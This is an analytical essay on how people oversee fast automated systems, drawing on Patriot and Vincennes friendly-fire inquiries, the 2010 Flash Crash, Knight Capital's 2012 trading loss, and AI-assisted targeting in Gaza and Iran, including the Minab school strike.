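An older US Army command experiment, *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, measured workload, understanding of the situation and how closely team members' mental models matched, none of which the DASH reports include. The least experienced level of command had the closest and most consistent match. Shared models did not improve elsewhere, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to training, doctrine, organisation or the command software, because too many things varied at once. They recommended smaller experiments with a well-trained team that was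 used to working together. DASH has the same weakness, since the crew's experience, the scenario and the software all change between runs.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) examines situation awareness, workload and trust in research on transparency and the handover of control. Military laboratories can evidently study awareness when they choose to.

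Work on Army planning software has so far focused on whether the tools function. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) presents a tool for exploring courses of action during live operations and reports early results showing that it is feasible, though the full system is still in development. *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) quotes an officer who says the Army's new command network lets a division move faster than before, but does not compare human and AI planners.

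NATO also used machine learning to support mission planning in its 2022 Spring Storm exercise, and a programme at its Allied Command Transformation found that AI made preparing air plans much more efficient. These results, too, are more about producing plans than about people's understanding of them.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a way to support decisions during ground combat. Where a full analysis would take too long, it suggests an "anytime" algorithm, which presents the plans it has evaluated so far and keeps searching for better ones. The commander gets a plan immediately, but a better one may replace it while they are still reading. If a better plan arrives every 30 seconds and the commander needs two minutes to understand one, each plan will be replaced before they finish studying it. They could ignore new plans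 until they have decided, or accept only large improvements. The study leaves open how the commander and the system should interact.

AI has also begun to do the battle manager's job. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots* relays a report that F-16, F/A-18 and F-35 pilots took direction from an AI system during a Pentagon test. A battle manager in DASH could compare several plans at a desk, but a pilot has to judge an instruction while flying and may have only a few seconds to do so.

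## Accident investigations: air defence and automated trading

Official inquiries describe, sometimes second by second, how people worked with fast machines in real operations. The machines in the best-documented cases were the Patriot missile system, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes and the trading programs of 2010 and 2012. They all followed rules that programmers had written and, unlike modern AI, did not learn from data. A modern AI system makes different errors, which investigators may find harder to trace than a faulty rule. The cases are more informative about the people, who, like users of an AI targeting system, had to decide quickly whether to trust a machine, often with little other information.

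### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace, so it has many more chances to misidentify an object.

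Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado strike aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

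Patriot had classified the aircraft by its flight profile and its failure to identify itself. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew looked for evidence beyond the symbol, but the only evidence it could get was the Tornado's missing identification reply, which was consistent with the symbol. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but nobody had loaded them at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring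 battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The extra time would have helped even if the crew had not used it to think. But the crew believed a missile was heading for its radar, and if that had been true, waiting would have been dangerous.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for this decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different events, such as the first detection and the final classification, but neither account explains the difference. If the crew had needed two minutes to get an answer from headquarters through the relay, the National Academies committee's ratio of time needed to time available would be 2 using the British figure and more than 12 using Hawley's. In both cases,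 the crew could not have checked in time.

### The safeguard that failed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, instead found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, whose pilot died.

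Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This was a failure of what Endsley calls agent awareness, since the director needed to know what the machine would do next. The standby setting gave people time to think, but the director unknowingly removed that time by giving an order that sounded like a precaution.

The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

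### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

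Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. American crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But they made only 11 engagements, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up 0.2% of engagements. Because real missiles were so rare, Patriot's low error rate per sortie was weak evidence that a particular "missile" label was right.

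The Board concluded that a largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It also blamed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many training exercises, and weak data links between air-defence systems. The Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

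Hawley also wants people to have more control, but doubts that they can use it without much better preparation. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. He describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

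Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the information did not reach the people who wrote the training and procedures. A 1992 paper by Hawley had summarised the research on automation for air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still common in a 2006 operational test, despite better software and a new coordination centre. In 2017 Hawley reported that such errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then, training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it was not much longer than before.

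### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft accurately. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's taped data with what the crew reported. Distances below are in nautical miles.

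| Time (GMT) | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off from Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away | Detects it by radar |
| 06:50 | 40 miles away | Hears a report of an F-14 fighter and continues radio warnings |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Keeps warning the aircraft, and the captain decides not to fire yet |
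| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | Soon begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | Receives the captain's order to fire |
| Shortly after | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Sees its missiles hit |

The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship leaned sharply as it turned at high speed to aim another. The captain kept his display on the boats and relied on an air-warfare adviser for information about the aircraft.

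The mistaken identity probably began with a stray signal. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at the airfield, which was used by both military and civilian aircraft, and the equipment's search area did not follow the airliner automatically. The weather that day could carry signals unusually far. The equipment briefly picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. Only one officer is known to have suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

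The sailor who then reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the investigation, accepted a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain that an attack is under way may reject information that doesn't fit. The air-warfare adviser passed the report to the captain without looking at his own console. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though the investigation could not establish that they had concluded this independently. The crew largely shared a wrong picture of the situation, which Endsley and Jones regard as the most dangerous case.

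The flight lasted about seven minutes. The captain heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired and, by Crist's estimate, had less than one minute for the final decision. That was too little time to resolve every doubt about the aircraft, but enough to check its altitude. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and looking at the console would have taken a few seconds.

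The ship's displays made that glance less likely. Its four large screens showed the position, course and speed of each track but could not show altitude in real time. Someone had to read the altitude from a small console and say it aloud, which is how the captain heard a false report even though the number on the console was accurate. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding a way to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The defence secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

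The reviewers disagreed about whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield with military jets, was heading for the ship, did not answer warnings, and could still have attacked from its true altitude. The crew also knew that waiting was risky. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first.

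Aegis reported the altitude correctly, but its designers did not intend it to identify types of aircraft, and the misleading signal came through the ship's own equipment, so the crew should not simply have trusted the system. An AI system that combined all the readings might have detected that the military code never reappeared. It might also have labelled the aircraft an F-14 with high confidence because of the stray signal, and a better display would then have presented the wrong label more clearly.

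The US Navy had a comparable failure on another Aegis cruiser in December 2024, when USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link and identification equipment had been failing, but the crew believed both were working. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after word of a possible mistake began to spread. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the failure to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly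 enough.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

In automated markets, many fast machines react to each other, and people try to understand the result. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

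At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The firm had sold as many contracts once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

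High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the firm's program sell faster. As an invented example, if volume rises from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program that sells 9% of the volume goes from selling 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even if no new buyer has appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

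At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the firm's program kept selling until about 2:51.

A five-second pause is too short for people to work out why a market is collapsing. If the pause caused the recovery, it did so mainly by interrupting the machines' reactions to each other and letting new offers to buy arrive. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Extreme falls often partly reverse by themselves, so a safeguard that acts only after an extreme fall will often come just before a recovery, even if it has no effect.

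Pauses affected trading in individual shares differently. Many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms withdrew, but the rest of the market kept trading with fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier.

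The exchange's pause stopped trading for everyone in one market. A firm that paused its own trading did not stop the other firms, just as a commander who pauses an AI system in battle does not stop the enemy.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American trading firm Knight Capital had much longer to react on 1 August 2012, when a software error cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., this server kept sending orders without detecting that it had already filled customers' requests. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in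 154 stocks.

People were present throughout, but they could not find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

From about 8:01, before the market opened, the system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that identified an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Because the staff did not know that this evidence existed, more time would not have helped them.

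The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million, although the loss probably did not build up evenly. Stopping the orders required much less understanding than repairing the software. Outer-loop control depends on this difference, and it also requires someone with the authority to stop the system before anybody knows the cause. The Commission found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for responding to such a failure, as well as automatic controls to stop the orders when the firm's exposure became too large.

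### More time or a better display?

The last two columns of the table are judgements about what might have happened, though the British inquiry supports the answer about time in the Tornado case.

| Case | Time available | What the machine knew | What people believed | Would more time have helped? | Would a better display have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | A track fitted its missile criteria and did not identify itself | A missile was attacking them | Probably, as the flight path changed | Only with data from other units |
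| F/A-18 | Very little once a launcher was ready | It had a false missile track and was in automatic mode | They were only preparing to fire | Yes, if the launchers had stayed on standby | Probably, if it had shown what "ready" would do |
| Iran Air 655 | Four minutes' warning, under one for the final decision | The aircraft was climbing | An F-14 was descending towards them | Perhaps, if someone had used it to check | Yes for the altitude, perhaps not for the decision |
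| Flash Crash | Seconds for futures, minutes for shares | Prices and volumes, but not their cause | The data might be wrong, or a disaster might have happened | Perhaps, if the whole market had stopped | Perhaps, if it had shown why prices were falling |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, at about $10 million a minute | An old function was causing an error | The new software was at fault | Not while trading continued | Yes, if it had raised the alarm before 9:30 |

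The Tornado case comes closest to a pure temporal mismatch, but the crew also lacked information that other units had. On the Vincennes and at Knight, the machine had a decisive fact that people did not use, so representation mismatch explains those cases better. The machine's speed made each error harder to correct, but slowing it down would have been enough to correct only some of them.

The study *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes military accidents such as those involving Patriot and the Vincennes partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software. This would help explain why accurate data were hard to see on the Vincennes and why known classification errors remained in Patriot.

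### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know the outcome, so the relevant clue stands out to them far more than it did to the crew. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crew had done what the Army trained it to do, and he doubts that it ever knew for certain that it had engaged the fighter. A fairer test is to list everything the crew could see at the time, including information that proved irrelevant, and ask how long another trained crew would need to find the clue.

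Accident inquiries also cover only failures. Two Patriot crews fired at friendly aircraft in 2003, but nobody has published a count of how often other crews saw a false missile symbol and held their fire. Crews could have caught none of two such errors (0%) or 198 of 200 (99%), and the same two accident reports would have followed. The Defense Science Board's figure of 41,000 sorties can't supply the missing rate, because it includes flights that never came near a Patriot battery and doesn't show how many errors crews corrected.

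For the same reason, accidents cannot show whether automation did more good than harm. Patriot's interceptions may have saved many lives, and a slower system might have stopped fewer missiles. Hawley believes human-factors specialists can predict quite well what kinds of error automation will produce, but not how many or when. Tests in which the organisers know the true identity of every target can supply some of the missing rates, although crews in a test expect something to go wrong.

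Even an inquiry with full access may lack the facts it needs. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot accidents. Early accounts can be even less reliable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving, but the ship's data later showed that it had been climbing. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) notes that the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East. Two days later, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the military blamed "incorrect targeting" but was still investigating how the mistake happened.

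## Wartime use: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Staff who plan attacks judge buildings, vehicles or people proposed as targets, and they can often choose when to strike, unlike an air-defence crew facing an approaching object. AI has made their work much faster, and critics blame that speed for civilian deaths in the wars in Gaza and Iran. The evidence is weaker than in the accident inquiries, because much of it comes from unnamed officials and there are no public records of how long staff spent on each target.

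### From sensor data to an approved strike

The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video with software. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalls that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven is a decision-support system, so the chain of command still has to approve each strike.

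Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound with several lorries in the yard. Maven combines the image with other data about the same place, such as drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and intelligence records. Computer-vision algorithms then pick out the lorries and label them, perhaps as missile launchers. If an analyst accepts the label, the compound becomes a nominated target. The software ranks it against other targets, suggests a weapon and sends the proposal to the people who can approve it. After the strike, analysts can record their damage assessment in the same system.

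*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes most of these steps. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

People can most easily assess the situation for themselves near the start of this chain. The analyst sees the image itself and may notice that the software has labelled an ordinary lorry a launcher. This check matters because Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. But the analyst may never look at an image that the software did not highlight.

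Staff have another opportunity to catch a mistake when they check for civilians nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that proposes additional data about a site, which a targeting officer can confirm or reject before staff use it in that check. The commander at the end of the chain sees a finished proposal and can judge whether the strike suits the operation, but would need another source to find out that the compound is no longer a military site.

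An old database entry is harder to catch than a mislabelled lorry because it may look equally convincing to everyone who reads it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the danger comes partly from using AI in workflows that depend on incomplete or outdated data. A perfectly accurate algorithm would not remove that danger.

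### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The two cells belonged to different organisations about two decades apart, and the corps seems to have achieved its result in exercises rather than in combat. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary by two academics, inaccurately describes this as reducing a team of 2,000 to 20.

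Probasco aimed to explain how the Army developed the software, not to measure its effects. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 appears to concern efficiency and includes no accuracy figures. It therefore suggests that a small staff can work as fast as a much larger one, but it isn't evidence that the 20 people understood their targets as well as the 2,000 did.

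Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, calls this an aim of 1,000 strikes an hour, but a decision to dismiss a target also counts. If 20 people split the decisions equally and one person handled each target, each person would have 72 seconds per target. With 2,000 people, each would have two hours. The 72-second figure is only an illustration, because the Army could spread the decisions over many units. But an armed force that uses AI to cut staff has less time to check each target than it would if it kept those people.

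The corps' soldiers also noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. The programme ran in 90-day cycles of development and testing, which gave the soldiers regular contact with the developers. Staff in the middle of a bombing campaign may not have that contact.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israelis and Palestinians, that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people, according to a summary by Utrecht University.

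Abraham's report rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Progressive Hub, which reposted part of the article, says all six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. One officer said they would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. An extract in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. The Guardian published a similar account, but this is not independent confirmation because, according to The Conversation, it used the same sources.

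The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the Israeli military acknowledged using AI but said that its output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. This does not establish how much those people knew, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

What the officer checked matters more than how long the check took. Checking that a target was male could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly linked to a militant group, however long the officer spent on it. Automation bias may have made officers less inclined to look further, but according to Abraham, the army had also told them that they did not need to.

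The army had more than 20 seconds to check each name, however quickly Lavender produced them, because a name can stay on a list for weeks, unlike a missile track. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for an hour each takes 37,000 hours, which 100 officers working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. The army may have thought that too slow or needed the officers elsewhere, but either would be a choice about priorities and staffing.

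### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and about 13,000 in the first month. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled these strikes and compressed targeting times "from days into seconds".

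The same statement says that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably describe different steps, and neither measures how long a person spent checking a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has also said that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. He added that people retain the final authority over what to attack, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports.

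It is unclear how much of Maven's work happened before the war. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. But Newsbomb's *Ο πρώτος πόλεμος με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the Post's reporting, says Maven proposed and ranked hundreds of targets during planning for a possible attack. Staff would have had more time to check targets proposed then.

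### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45, around an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports put it as high as about 180.

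The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The main claims about the strike do not all have equally good support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The strike destroyed a working school and killed more than 150 people | Reports from many outlets and a United Nations investigation |
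| Walls had separated the school from the military base for years | Commercial satellite images |
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Pentagon testimony to Congress |
| American missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials and the UN investigation |
| The target data were out of date | Unnamed officials, in March and September |
| An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 | Unnamed officials |
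| Maven held the site as a military target, and it became a recommended first-day target | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials |
| AI independently chose to attack a school | No published evidence |

**Outdated intelligence** is the best-supported explanation. The site had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. The school also had its own website. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had nonetheless created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

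The officials told Bloomberg that the analyst had recorded the changes in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The people who approved the strike may never have seen the note, so the press's phrase "ignored warnings" may be too strong. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff did not act on e-mails that identified their software error.

**Over-reliance on AI** is the explanation most directly about the speed gap, and the hardest to assess. According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, those staff thought the software was doing a check that Palantir had never promised.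 In Endsley's terms, this is a failure of teamwork awareness, because the staff did not know which tasks the software was performing.

Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these features have caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped catch the error, although nobody has published a test of them on the Minab data.

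In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The September account does not necessarily contradict them, because people failed to update the database and others may then have relied on software to detect that it was out of date.

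Staff cuts may also have removed a safeguard. The officials said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

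### The Pentagon inquiry and the September hearing

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. On 19 May, Cooper told lawmakers that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports.

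In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

Members of Congress have been asking about human review since the first weeks of the war. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether and when people review AI output, and whether anyone had verified the school as a target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Republican representative Rob Wittman told NOTUS he was confident a human was in the loop (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). His statement addresses human authority, but not what the human did, which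 the Democrats had also asked about.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses could explain the risk but not supply the military's records. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

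### Does a fast campaign mean shallow review?

One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. Hehir also suggests that AI may be identifying targets faster than people can fully verify them. They may be right, but we can't tell from the number of strikes, because many teams can work in parallel.

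If targets enter and leave review at a steady rate, the average time each one spends there is 86 seconds multiplied by the number under review at once. That is 86 seconds with one target under review and about 72 minutes with 50. Nobody outside the military knows how many are actually under review at once.

Staff can also review targets before a war begins. Suppose they prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets in the preceding four weeks, with ten teams each working twelve hours a day and handling one target at a time. Each target would get about 3 hours and 45 minutes. Minab seems to have been chosen beforehand, since it was on the first-day list and the missiles arrived about an hour after the bombing began.

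These calculations could also overstate the time available. If the ten teams rejected four candidates for every target they approved, the average would fall to 45 minutes. The limit is tighter for work that only a few people can do. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets during the day would have at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, and might spend much less if he or she approved a whole list at once.

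The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave more direct evidence of haste, saying that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had compressed the time for finalising targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how they fit an operation's aims, took hours in past conflicts. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. This still does not show how long anyone spent verifying a particular site.

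On this account, people set the deadline and the software let them meet it. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so it used the time AI saved to strike more targets at once. Surprise may have justified that for mobile launchers and command posts. But buildings stay in place, and waiting until the second day to strike one that was in doubt would often have lost little military advantage.

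More review time might not have saved the school either. A reviewer with a recent satellite image might have seen the football pitch within minutes, but without one, an hour spent on a record labelling the site a "Revolutionary Guard facility" might only have made them more certain that it was. The lack of time mattered if it stopped staff from looking for a recent image.

Early preparation can even make errors more likely if nobody repeats the checks. Suppose 1% of the military sites on a list change to civilian use each year. Of 1,000 sites last checked a year ago, about 10 would have changed, compared with about 96 if the last check was ten years ago. These figures are invented, but they show why the date of the last check can matter more than how long the check took.

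### Records that would settle the question

The Pentagon could answer most of these questions with records of four kinds:

- **Review logs** would show when each person opened and approved the Minab record, and whether they also looked at recent imagery. A long entry would not prove careful reading, since someone can leave a screen open, but an approval after a few seconds with no image opened would be strong evidence of a shallow check.
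- **The history of the target data** would show when someone last verified the site, whether Maven displayed that date, and who could have seen the analyst's note from 2019.
- **Staffing and rejection figures** would show how many people reviewed targets and how many candidates they turned down or changed. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because it could mean that the nominations were good or that nobody examined them.
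- **Assessments after the strikes** would show how many other targets were wrong. If investigators examined a random 200 of the first day's targets and found no errors, a true error rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely.

Investigators could test the link between speed and error directly by combining the logs with the assessments. They could then compare review times for targets that turned out to be wrong with times for similar targets that were right. If reviewers had spent just as long on the wrong targets, the errors would more probably have come from the data or from what the reviewers looked at.

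Some of these records may not exist. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify them, according to Airwars. CNA reports that the military now says it cannot tell which of its strikes involved AI. If that is also true of the strikes on Iran, investigators could establish that the Minab data were wrong without being able to tell what part the software played.

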